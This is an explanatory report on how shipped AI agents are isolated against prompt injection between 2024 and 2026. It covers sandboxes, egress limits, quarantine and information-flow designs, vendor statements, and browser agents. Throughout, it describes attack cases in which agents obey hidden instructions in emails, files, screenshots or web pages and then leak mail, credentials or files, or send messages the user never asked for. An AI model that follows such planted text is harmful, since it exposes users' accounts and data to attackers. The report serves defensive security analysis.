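# Adoption of isolation architectures in shipped AI agent products, 2024 to 2026

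## What counts as isolating an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. Software around the model supplies tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a connection to the user's mail, and the model chooses which to use and when. Between 2024 and 2026, AI companies shipped agents as browsers, programming assistants and office assistants. Nearly all of them read material written by strangers, who can plant instructions for the agent in it. An isolation architecture uses software outside the model to enforce rules on what the agent can reach or do, so the limits hold even if the model follows the planted instructions.

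The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break the loop into steps. The software gives the model the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The model writes a tool call, a line of text with the tool's name and parameters. The software runs the call and adds the result to this text, called the context. The model then reads the whole context again and writes the next call. The model never accesses a mail server itself, for example, but writes a request that a program carries out, so a rule can be applied between the request and its execution.

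### Why the model cannot sort instructions from data

Everything in the context reaches the model as one sequence. Developers put tags around the parts (this came from the user, this came from a web page), but the tags are only more text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so the database engine cannot mistake the contents for a command. A language model offers no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

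In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on models' internal activations to detect which speaker a model attributes a passage to. The classifiers showed that text written in a user's style was attributed to the user even when it was inside a tag for tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

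The resulting attack is prompt injection, in which text the model processes contains instructions that redirect it. The attack is indirect when the text arrives through a page, email, file or tool result, and direct when it arrives in the user's own request, for instance because someone tricked the user into pasting it. The user is usually the victim of prompt injection, whereas in jailbreaking the user tries to persuade a model to ignore its restrictions.

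A model that has been fooled can do harm only through the data and tools it has access to. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three properties that together allow data theft: the agent has access to private data, it takes in content an attacker could have written, and it can communicate outward. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The outward channel is easy to underestimate, since a web request, an automatically loaded image or a link the user clicks can each carry stolen data in its address. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third property to include any change the agent can make to the world. This seems right, because an agent that deletes mail does damage without sending anything out. Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run without supervision.

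### The inbox example

Suppose an assistant can read and send mail from a user's account, and the user asks it to summarize the inbox. One message, from a stranger, contains white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward all the other messages to an outside address. When the assistant fetches the mail, this text enters the context with the rest. If the model treats it as an instruction, the next tool call forwards the messages. The user still gets a summary and may not notice that anything else happened.

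OpenAI has demonstrated a very similar attack on its own browser agent. According to CyberScoop, a planted email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's boss. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation.

Forwarding is the attacker's first choice in the inbox example, but the planted line could also make the summary leave out an important message or include a link that leaks data when clicked. A defense can stop the forwarding without preventing either of these.

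### Sandboxes, and why connected accounts lie outside them

A sandbox uses the operating system, a container or a virtual machine to restrict the files, processes and network available to whatever the agent runs. If the mail assistant runs its code in a container on the vendor's servers, the planted line cannot make it read the user's tax folder or install a program on the user's laptop. The planted line can still make the assistant forward the mail, because the inbox is with the mail provider, outside the container, and the user has given the assistant a credential to read and send mail there. The provider carries out the forwarding on its own machines as an authorized call.

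A buyer who knows only that a product "uses a sandbox" does not know how well it protects the mail, calendars and shared drives connected to it. In *ShadowLeak* (2025), the security company Radware showed that a single email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak inbox data when the user had connected it to Gmail and allowed it to browse. The agent ran in OpenAI's cloud and sent the data from there, so, as Radware pointed out, no defense on the user's computer or the employer's network could detect the leak. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

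Sandboxes are still useful. For a coding agent, whose most dangerous tool is the command line, a sandbox restricts much of what an attacker would want to do.

### Restricting the outward channel

A second kind of isolation blocks the last step of the theft, when the data leaves. Its network form is egress control, which limits the outside destinations to which the agent's environment may send data. For a mail assistant, the limits must also cover the links and images in its answers and the people it may write to. One remedy Meta proposes for an almost identical "Email-Bot" is a send tool that accepts only recipients the user already trusts. The forwarding then fails even if the planted line fools the model. A cruder rule that allows traffic only to the mail provider would not stop the forwarding, because the stolen data leaves through that provider.

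Anthropic ran into a version of this problem with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine that could reach only approved domains, which had to include the one for Anthropic's API. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the company's engineers wrote. They now think of approving a domain as granting access to every function that can be reached through it, and they added a proxy that rejects any key except the virtual machine's own.

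Even a strict rule about destinations doesn't control the content, so the summary can still be false. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that a rule allowing mail to colleagues keeps data inside the organization but doesn't stop a message asking a coworker to approve something they shouldn't.

### Quarantining the untrusted text

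The third kind keeps the attacker's words away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models and a piece of ordinary software he called the controller. The privileged model has the tools and hears only from the user. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. For the inbox the sequence runs like this:

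1. The privileged model asks for the emails. The controller fetches them and stores them under a name, say VAR1, without showing them to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the actual text to the quarantined model and stores what comes back as VAR2.
3. The privileged model, which knows only that VAR2 exists, asks the controller to display it to the user.

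The instruction to forward mail reaches only a model that cannot send mail, so nothing is forwarded. But the quarantined model can still do what the attacker wants through the text of the summary. If it read all the messages together, it can encode their contents in a link, or ask the user to paste a block of gibberish into some website. Giving each email its own quarantined call, a variant that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call map-reduce, reduces the problem considerably, because the call that reads the hostile email has no access to the others and can corrupt only its own part of the summary.

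The pattern works less well for harder requests. If the user says "reply to Julia with what she's asking for", the quarantined model drafts a reply and the privileged model sends it without seeing it, so a planted instruction can alter the reply. CaMeL, a later Google DeepMind design, addresses a flaw in the pattern. In Willison's summary, it checks at every step where the data may go. A strict quarantine also cannot do tasks in which the next action should depend on what an email says. Wang and colleagues complain that most benchmarks leave out such tasks and so make defenses of this type look better than they are. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use.

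### Following the data with labels

Information-flow control (IFC) lets the model read an attacker's text but tracks where all data came from. It labels each piece of data with how trustworthy it is and who may read it. Whatever the model writes inherits the labels of everything it read, and a program outside the model checks those labels against a policy before each action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, distinguishes IFC, which governs what may happen to information after the agent gets it, from sandboxing, which determines whether the agent gets it at all.

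In the inbox, every message from outside is labeled "untrusted" and the user's mail is labeled "for the user only". The forwarding call then fails both because untrusted text influenced the choice to send and because the recipient is not a permitted reader. Systems differ in which of these they check. FIDES, a research design, uses labels to stop untrusted data from triggering high-privilege actions. Labels suit connected accounts well because the assistant has to read private mail to be useful and may have to send some too.

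Nobody can yet tell which parts of its input a model used. The safe assumption is that it used all of them, so after one pass through the inbox, everything the assistant writes counts as both private and untrusted, including the reply the user wants to send. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. IFC systems can allow exceptions, but someone must authorize each one, and attackers will target them. IFC also doesn't stop the false summary, because the user is allowed to read it.

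### Training, logging out and asking the user

Vendors also rely on three measures that do not count as isolation in the sense used here.

Model-level defenses are training, system prompts, probes and classifiers that make a successful attack less likely. Classifiers belong in this group because they are models that an attacker can try to fool, although some researchers count them as system-level protection because they run as separate components. A well-trained model will usually ignore an instruction planted in an email, but repeated attempts are more likely to succeed, and an attacker can easily send many emails. Anthropic reports that on one red-teaming benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Newer results are better. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, records a July 2026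 evaluation in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models with a classifier checking their actions. That result is impressive, but the evaluation covered only 72 scenarios, and attackers can devise others.

In logged-out mode, a browser agent works without the user's account sessions. Fortune (2025) described it as one of the protections in OpenAI's Atlas browser. It resembles isolation because the limit holds whatever the model does, but the agent also cannot use the accounts for the user's own tasks. A logged-out agent cannot leak the user's inbox because it cannot open it, so a user who wants an inbox summary has to log in and lose the protection.

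A confirmation prompt asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. A user who asked for a summary would have good reason to refuse a request to forward forty emails to a stranger, if they read it. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, according to the company's logs. Many of those requests were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't measure mistakes, but it does suggest that users pay little attention after seeing many prompts. Prompts also don't cover actions the designers considered harmless. Willison describes a May 2026 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain externally hosted images, and opening one of the emails sent data to the attacker.

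### Grades of adoption

This report uses four grades to describe how far a design has made it into products, regardless of how well it works. "Published research only" means that no product includes the design, as with the dual-LLM pattern when Willison first posted it. "Experimental or opt-in" means that the design has shipped but stays off until a user or administrator turns it on. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's outbound requests, reached personal accounts as an opt-in setting in June 2026. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed it but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against determined data thieves.

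The third grade is on by default but can be turned off. Claude Cowork's list of approved domains is an example. The fourth grade is always enforced. For example, claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, uses a container to run any code that Claude writes, and the user has no way to run that code elsewhere.

Each mechanism gets its own grade, so one product can have several grades. Cowork's first version ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine. When the machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved locally installed connectors outside. The grade "always enforced" still applies to the isolation of the code Cowork runs, but it has never applied to the accounts a user connects. A model-level defense does not become isolation when it is turned on by default. For example, the action-checking classifier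 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, became the default on most plans in August 2026 but still counts as a model-level defense.

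## Do vendors say prompt injection is solved?

No. Since August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity have each publicly described prompt injection as an unsolved problem, and Microsoft has told developers to assume that an attacker can make an agent do anything its user can do. People who say the problem can't be solved may mean that no model resists every attack, or that no system built around a model can be safe. Vendors mostly accept the claim about models and avoid or deny the claim about systems. Several also say they can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

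### What the companies said, and when

The earliest of the statements is Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, from August 26, 2025, when the company gave 1,000 subscribers an extension that lets Claude click and type in their browser. Anthropic wrote that it still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release. It compared prompt injection attacks to phishing emails and said it wanted their success rates "much closer to zero", but didn't say whether zero was possible.

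OpenAI launched its Atlas browser on October 21, 2025, with little explanation of how it would handle prompt injection. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, responded the next day in a long post on X. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) reproduces most of it. After listing the company's training methods, guardrails and detection systems, Stuckey wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that adversaries would spend significant time and resources on it. OpenAI pointed to this post when Fortune asked for comment, according to *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025), so it is fair to read the post as the company's position.

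Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, took the same position on the same day. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's security team calling prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry". One day earlier, the browser company Brave had published an attack that hid instructions in screenshots as nearly invisible text. Perplexity had said of a previous Brave finding, from August, "This vulnerability is fixed." Both statements can be true, since a company can fix every flaw that researchers report and still be vulnerable to new attacks. But when the security firm LayerX reported a link that could extract mail and calendar data, Perplexity allegedly replied that it saw "no security impact", according to PPC Land.

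In November 2025 Anthropic opened its browser extension to everyone on its Max plan and called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". It added that no browser agent is immune and that even a 1% attack success rate is a meaningful risk.

Google published *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) on December 8, while it was preparing to release agent features in the browser. Writing for Chrome's security team, Parker called indirect prompt injection an "open challenge" and wrote that the model that plans the agent's actions is "inherently vulnerable" because it reads web pages. Google aimed to make attacks difficult and costly, using both fixed rules and classifiers.

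The National Cyber Security Centre post comparing prompt injection with SQL injection appeared the same day. Its author, David C, argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. He compares it instead to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with high privileges into using them on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and argues that training and filters can only reduce the risk. He therefore advises developers to limit what the system can do once someone has fooled it. For example, he favors giving a model that reads a stranger's email no more privileges than the stranger has. If the remaining risk is still intolerable, he says, the job may not suit a language model. He also tells buyers to beware of any product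 whose maker claims to "stop" the attack.

He also worries that companies are now adding language models to most applications in much the same way that they once added databases to websites. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when much of the web already relied on databases and few sites had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults.

In the most widely reported statement, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 22, 2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had just updated Atlas after its own automated attacker found a new class of attacks. It said that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging", but that finding and fixing attacks faster could materially reduce the risk.

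The bluntest vendor statement comes from Anthropic, which wrote in May 2026 that even with the best defenses, "protection in the model layer will never be 100% effective", and so it cannot stand alone. In June, the OWASP researcher Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), a report from a security conference.

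Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, also from 2026, gives designers a rule of thumb that anything an agent can do at its user's request, an attacker can also make it do with an injection, and the model can do by mistake. Microsoft uses this rule to explain why security can't depend solely on training and classifiers.

By August 2026 Anthropic had softened its language. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* calls prompt injection "a moving target" and says the company's defenses gave it the confidence to release the extension on every paid plan. Anthropic's test results had improved greatly by then, with attacks on its newest models succeeding 0.3% of the time or less when all safeguards were on. OpenAI's undated explainer *Understanding prompt injections* uses similarly mild language, calling prompt injection "an evolving security challenge".

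### Who claims what

| Speaker | No model resists every attack | No system can be safe | Risk can fall to an acceptable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asserts it outright | Does not claim it; proposes hard limits on damage | Asserts it, and released its browser extension on that basis |
| OpenAI | Says a full solution is unlikely | Does not claim it; calls guarantees "challenging" | Says it can reduce risk materially |
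| Parker for Google | Asserts it of any planner that reads web pages | Does not claim it | Implies it |
| Microsoft | Treats it as a design assumption | Denies it, for actions under a flow policy | Offers a guarantee instead |
| Perplexity, in PPC Land | Says "unsolved", with no forecast | Does not claim it | Implies it by releasing Comet to everyone |

The usual argument that models can't fully prevent prompt injection is based on how they work today. *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (Schneier, 2025) calls the weakness a fundamental property of current language models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, July 2026) says that prevention is impossible "in the general case" but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied that nobody had proved the general claim, and that a model might avoid the weakness if it didn't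 take in all its text as one undifferentiated stream. The reader has a point, because the claim is well supported for current models but is a forecast when extended to all future ones.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make an argument that would still apply if the architecture changed. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. Nothing in it looks like a planted command. The agent should act on the email if the approval is real but not if an attacker invented it, and it lacks the evidence to tell which is true. They conclude, informally, that no fixed policy can stop all attacks of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. When they automated such attacks, the attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant on which fewer than 1% of fixed attacks had worked.

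This is a stronger result than the argument from architecture, but it doesn't show that no system can be safe. An assistant that refuses every approval arriving by email is safe from this attack, though inconvenient to use. One that can look up the approval in the finance department's own records doesn't have to trust the email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian want designers to build in more verification of this kind. Their argument shows that a safe system must either leave some tasks undone or have extra machinery for checking.

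No vendor in the table says that a safe system is impossible. Willison comes closest, but only about one kind of product. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) recalls writing two days before Anthropic's pilot that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". He found Anthropic's approach the most open-eyed he had seen but still felt it was "doomed to failure". He is comfortable letting coding agents drive a browser that has none of his logins, and regularly does so. He objects to agents that read strangers' text with access to the user's accounts.

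Microsoft comes closest to saying that prompt injection is solved. It says that a policy under which untrusted data can never influence a consequential action "closes off prompt injection". This is right for actions if data is correctly labeled as trusted or untrusted and the list of consequential actions is complete, but the policy doesn't prevent false summaries. Microsoft's GitHub prototype, however, treats everything in a private repository as trusted, so hostile text that a colleague pasted there would presumably get through. OpenAI's doubts about guarantees probably reflect a different product. A general browser agent has to let web pages influence what it does next, because most of its tasks depend on responding to what it reads there.

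Of the vendors, Anthropic argues most openly that some risk is acceptable. In May 2026 it said the downside of not deploying agents had grown so large that the balance "tips heavily toward adoption", as long as the products can be made safe. This standard can still rule out a release, and Anthropic cited its own Claude Mythos Preview as a model whose potential for damage was too high to ship that April.

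None of these statements gives a rate that would be low enough, though. Anthropic called 1% a meaningful risk in the same announcement that widened access to its extension. Willison objects that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security says that until there are clearer boundaries on what these systems may do, it is reasonable to be skeptical that the tradeoff makes sense for everyday users.

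### Is it like a scam?

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, which makes the lack of a full solution sound familiar and manageable, since people still use email even though some fall for phishing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) develops the comparison with the example of a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker or make threats. The employer expects a few to succeed, so the refund software limits how much any worker can give away and flags suspicious messages. On this view, an AI agent should have similar limits.

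The comparison describes the attacks accurately. In 2025, outside researchers attacked ChatGPT with an email that read like a routine office message about a restructuring and told the assistant it had "full authorization" to fetch and submit an employee's details. The attack worked half the time in testing. A filter that looks for odd commands would find little in such a message, and OpenAI concedes that catching it is as hard as detecting a lie. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic said a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

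The refund example also supports isolation, because it leads to the sensible remedy of limiting the damage a deceived agent can do. In December 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had used the scam comparison mainly to introduce a program of finding attacks and retraining the model against them.

Willison had responded to a similar comparison two months earlier, after Stuckey wrote that users should eventually be able to trust the agent as they would their most competent and security-aware colleague. He objected that an AI system "cannot be held accountable for its actions". He said he would let a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing his trust.

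This reply better explains why people don't rob their friends than why they don't get conned. An agent that follows a planted instruction is more like the victim of a con than a thief, and the threat of punishment does little to stop people who don't know they are being deceived. Still, people who will have to answer for a mistake tend to check before they send money, and an employer who lets a clerk issue refunds usually absorbs the loss when a customer cheats the clerk. It is much less clear who pays when a browser agent is deceived. OpenAI advises users to limit logins and review confirmations carefully, which leaves them much of the work of preventing attacks. Willison considers this an unfair burden.

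The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison because the weakness is technical rather than human. Training can make people more careful, but only OpenAI can repair its model, so the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. This objection seems too harsh on the refund example, where the company is responsible for building the limits. But the technical difference is real. A human assistant who read the email that made OpenAI's agent resign on its user's behalf would know it did not come from the person who assigned the task.

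Unlike people, agents are also copies of one another, so an attack that works on one can work on every user's agent until the company changes something. But this uniformity also helps OpenAI defend them, because it can watch for attacks across all its users and send everyone the fix. Willison thinks this should mean each new attack works only briefly.

Stuckey also compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, concluding that everyone needs to understand responsible use. Willison doubts that the average user ever learned to avoid viruses. He notes that the fight against them has gone much better on phones, where the operating system tightly restricts what any program can do.

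## Why did browser agents move from remote sandboxes to users' logged-in browsers?

The first browser agents worked under restrictions, on machines that held nothing belonging to the user. Vendors then moved agents into users' own browsers, mainly because much useful work requires an account and the user's browser is already signed in. They never moved all of them. In December 2026, OpenAI offers a remote browser as well as local ones, and the remote browser can also sign in to websites.

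### From separate machines to the user's own browser

Anthropic began in October 2024 with computer use, a developer tool that let Claude operate a desktop and a browser through commands such as click and type. Developers had to supply the computer, and Anthropic advised them to use a dedicated virtual machine or container. An attack would then reach only what the developer had put in that environment.

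In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own browser on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the company trained the agent to hand control to the user when a site required a password or payment details, and the agent took no screenshots while the user typed them. OpenAI also trained it to decline banking transactions. In July 2025 Operator became part of ChatGPT agent, which kept the remote browser.

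That same month, Perplexity announced Comet, a complete browser that people use as their own. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes how Comet's assistant automates research and sorts email from within the browser. In August, Anthropic began piloting Claude for Chrome, an extension to a browser people already had. OpenAI's Atlas followed in October and invited new users to import their saved passwords and browsing history. Google built Gemini's agent features into the user's own Chrome browser, with rules it calls origin sets that limit which sites the agent may use for a task.

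### What a remote browser protects

A website recognizes a returning user by a cookie, a piece of text that the browser stores after login and sends back with each request. Whoever controls a browser with that cookie can act as the user without knowing the password.

A remote browser starts without the user's sign-ins. OpenAI's current one does not use the tabs, history, saved passwords, cookies, extensions or sign-ins of the user's personal browser, according to *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. If a web page takes over the agent or exploits a flaw in the browser, the attacker controls a computer in a data center that has no access to the user's files.

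A remote browser doesn't protect the accounts a user signs into there. ChatGPT agent kept its cookies between sessions, so a login made for one task remained available during later ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page, gives the example of a user who asks for a restaurant that suits a group's calendar and recent emails. During the search, the agent reads a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another website. The remote browser doesn't prevent this, because the user has given the agent access to the mail and the agent can also reach other websites.

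The cloud browser that replaced ChatGPT agent has a secure sign-in form that sends the password directly to the remote browser. The password is never exposed to the model, so an attacker who tricks the model can't get it that way. But the agent then works in the signed-in session, which stays open for future tasks until it expires, and an attacker who redirects the agent can use that session without the password.

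Where the browser runs greatly affects the safety of the user's computer, but the safety of the user's accounts depends mainly on how many of them the agent can use. A remote browser usually gives the agent access to fewer accounts than the user's own browser would, because the user has to sign in to each site deliberately.

### What the agent gains from existing logins

Many services have connectors, which let Claude use them through the service's programming interface. At Claude in Chrome's general release, Anthropic explained the need for browser access by pointing out that many other services have none, including internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals. An agent that can click and type in the user's browser can operate all of these because it uses the same pages and login as the user.

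OpenAI made a broader argument for Atlas. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) calls the browser the place "where all of your work, tools, and context come together". The agent could continue a task the user had already started in a tab, or read a team's past documents and write a brief from them. OpenAI also said agent mode was faster in Atlas than before.

The user's own browser can also open some sites that a remote one can't, a practical advantage that the launch announcements didn't dwell on. Websites often block automated visitors, and OpenAI warns that a site may refuse its cloud browser even though it works normally in the user's own. Atlas had less of this problem. Willison (2025) noticed that it identified itself to websites with the same text as ordinary Chrome. A browser in a vendor's data center also can't open an internal dashboard that is reachable only from the company's network.

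The drawback of using a logged-in browser is that the agent starts with access to every signed-in account, whether or not the task needs it. OpenAI said that a successful attack on its Atlas browser could hypothetically do anything a user can do in a browser, including sending money and deleting cloud files.

Atlas did place some hard limits on its agent, which could not run code in the browser, install extensions, download files or open other applications. According to Willison's notes, it also had no access to saved passwords or autofill data. Like a sandbox, these limits protect the user's computer but not their accounts.

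### Why the same-origin policy does not stop the agent

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one page from reading data from a page with a different origin. Two pages have the same origin only if their addresses share a scheme (http or https), host name and port number, so the http and https versions of the same page have different origins. The policy lets a user keep a bank and a dubious forum open in neighboring tabs without a script on the forum reading the bank balance.

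The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users. A user can copy a bank balance and paste it into a forum because the browser treats this as the user's own decision. An agent moves data in much the same way. It reads the bank's page into its context, then goes to the forum and types into the comment box. The browser doesn't block this because no script has crossed from one origin to the other. If the agent follows an instruction planted on the forum page to post the balance, it leaks data that the policy would have stopped a forum script from reading.

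The security team at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated this on Comet in August 2025. In Vardanyan's account, they hid instructions in white text on a white background and in HTML comments, which the browser doesn't display. When the user asked Comet to summarize the page, it followed the instructions and acted on other sites, for example by fetching one-time passwords from the user's email. Perplexity said it had fixed the flaw.

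Brave's second finding, published in October, was an attack through screenshots. When a user gave Comet a screenshot of the page, it followed hidden instructions to open the user's Perplexity account page, find the email address and put it into the URL of an outside website. In an attack on another browser, Fellou, the user only had to ask it to visit a page for it to open Gmail and send out the title of a recent email. Willison could not tell from Brave's post whether either company had fixed its flaw. Brave has a commercial interest in these findings, but it demonstrated working attacks, and the weakness they exploit follows from how the products work.

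### How often agents carry data between sites

Demonstrations show that an attack can work but not how often. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) introduces SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often attacks succeed. It uses imitations of ten kinds of websites that hold private data, such as banks, pharmacies and webmail, and imitations of X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, where the data could leak. In each run, the user asks the agent to do an ordinary task involving private information on one site, then another ordinary task on a second site, where the attacker has planted a request for that information. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

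The tests covered Comet, Atlas and three open-source agents (BrowserOS, SeeAct and VisualWebArena). The open-source agents did 100 runs for each of the 50 pairs of sites. Comet and Atlas did only three per pair, because someone had to operate them by hand.

Atlas leaked the data in 99 of those 150 runs, or 66%. Comet leaked it in 61% to 67% of runs, depending on which of three models it used. The attacks succeeded most often on Google Forms, where the attacker wrote the whole page and the user's task was to fill it in. Atlas leaked the data in 29 of 30 runs there, compared with 12 to 20 of 30 on each of the other sites.

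These rates are very high for products in public use with 2026 models. Three runs give little information about any single pair of sites, but 150 are enough to rule out a rare accident. The attacks on Comet and Atlas were also fairly simple, written by hand and never refined against the product. When Wang and colleagues let a model improve the planted text over repeated tries against BrowserOS running GPT-5.4, leaks from the pharmacy site to Reddit rose from 5% to 31%. The results don't apply to every browser agent. For example, the test did not include Claude in Chrome, whose classifiers check each action against the user's request.

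Without an attack, BrowserOS never leaked when it visited the two sites one after the other, but it leaked every time the second page displayed the first inside a frame. In the framed runs, the user asked for a summary of the whole page to go into a text box, and the agent included what it saw in the frame.

I would not read much into that 100%, since the agent did roughly what the user asked.

 Many banks and mail services also refuse to load inside another site's frame, which would prevent this particular leak.

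### A same-origin rule for agents

Wang and colleagues also built a defense, SOPGuard, and added it to BrowserOS. It is a form of information-flow control, with web origins as the labels:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label giving the page's origin.
2. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the model which stored texts it drew on, and the summary inherits their labels.
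3. When the agent is about to type into a page, ordinary code compares the labels on the text with the origin of the page. If any label differs, the browser stops and asks the user.

The second step is meant to avoid label explosion, which here would mean a warning each time the agent typed anything after visiting a second site. Asking the model usually works well. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the predicted labels overlapped with the correct ones by at least 95.5% on average, even when the data came from ten origins.

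But it also means that SOPGuard doesn't fully qualify as isolation, because a model that has been tricked can supply the wrong label. Wang and colleagues tried to exploit this with planted text claiming that the private data came from the attacker's own page. The versions they wrote by hand had almost no effect, while versions refined by a model raised the violation rate slightly after many more attempts. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

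On the original benchmark, SOPGuard reduced violations to zero, with and without an attack. Transfers that the user approves don't count as violations, so a user who clicks "Approve" without reading could still leak the data.

SOPGuard made tasks take 2% to 6% longer. Success rates on three general benchmarks of web tasks did not change by a statistically significant amount. With GPT-5.4, for example, the Mind2Web score went from 0.328 to 0.324. On 100 harmless tasks that involved several sites, BrowserOS succeeded every time with or without SOPGuard. The extra model calls also cost money. The scores don't reflect how often users have to answer warnings, which could be the biggest drawback for people who regularly move data between sites.

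### Working logged out

Atlas offered a simpler protection called logged-out mode. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent used none of the browser's existing cookies in this mode, so websites treated it as a new visitor. It could sign in to an account only with the user's specific approval. In December 2025 OpenAI recommended this mode for any task that didn't need a signed-in site. For tasks that did, it suggested signing in only to the sites involved.

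Logged-out mode worked well for comparing flight prices or researching a product. It did not work well for answering email, checking a calendar, updating a customer database, or several of the tasks featured in OpenAI's advertising for Atlas, such as reading a team's past documents. It therefore protected people best when they used Atlas for tasks that a remote browser could mostly have done.

The sign-in exception limits the harm a tricked agent can do. An agent signed in only to a grocery store can be tricked into ordering the wrong food, but it can't read the user's mail. The user has to set this up for each task, however, and Atlas appealed to people because their logins were already there.

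### Where the products stand in December 2026

OpenAI shut down Atlas on August 9, 2026, less than ten months after its launch, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser no longer receives updates. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, describes the closure as more a reshuffle than a retreat from browsing, because OpenAI was merging its separate products into one desktop app. OpenAI has also discontinued ChatGPT agent and replaced both products with three ways for an agent to browse, which differ mainly in the logins they start with.

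| Browser | Where it runs | Accounts the agent can use at the start |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | OpenAI's servers | None until the user signs in there |
| ChatGPT built-in browser | The desktop app | None until the user signs in there |
| Codex Chrome extension (OpenAI) | The user's Chrome | Those in the user's Chrome profile |
| Claude in Chrome | The user's Chrome | Those in the user's Chrome profile |
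| Claude Cowork's built-in browser | The desktop app | Those whose cookies the user imports |
| Comet | The user's computer | Those the user has signed into in Comet |
| Gemini in Chrome | The user's Chrome | Those in the user's Chrome profile, within Google's limits on sites |

The cloud browser's short history shows how hard it is to do without logins. When it launched in July 2026, it could not sign in to websites, according to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It was both remote and logged out, the safest combination any of these products has had. Notebookcheck reports that sign-in arrived on August 25, less than seven weeks after launch. OpenAI may have planned to add it from the beginning, since the July page listed sign-in only as unavailable "at launch".

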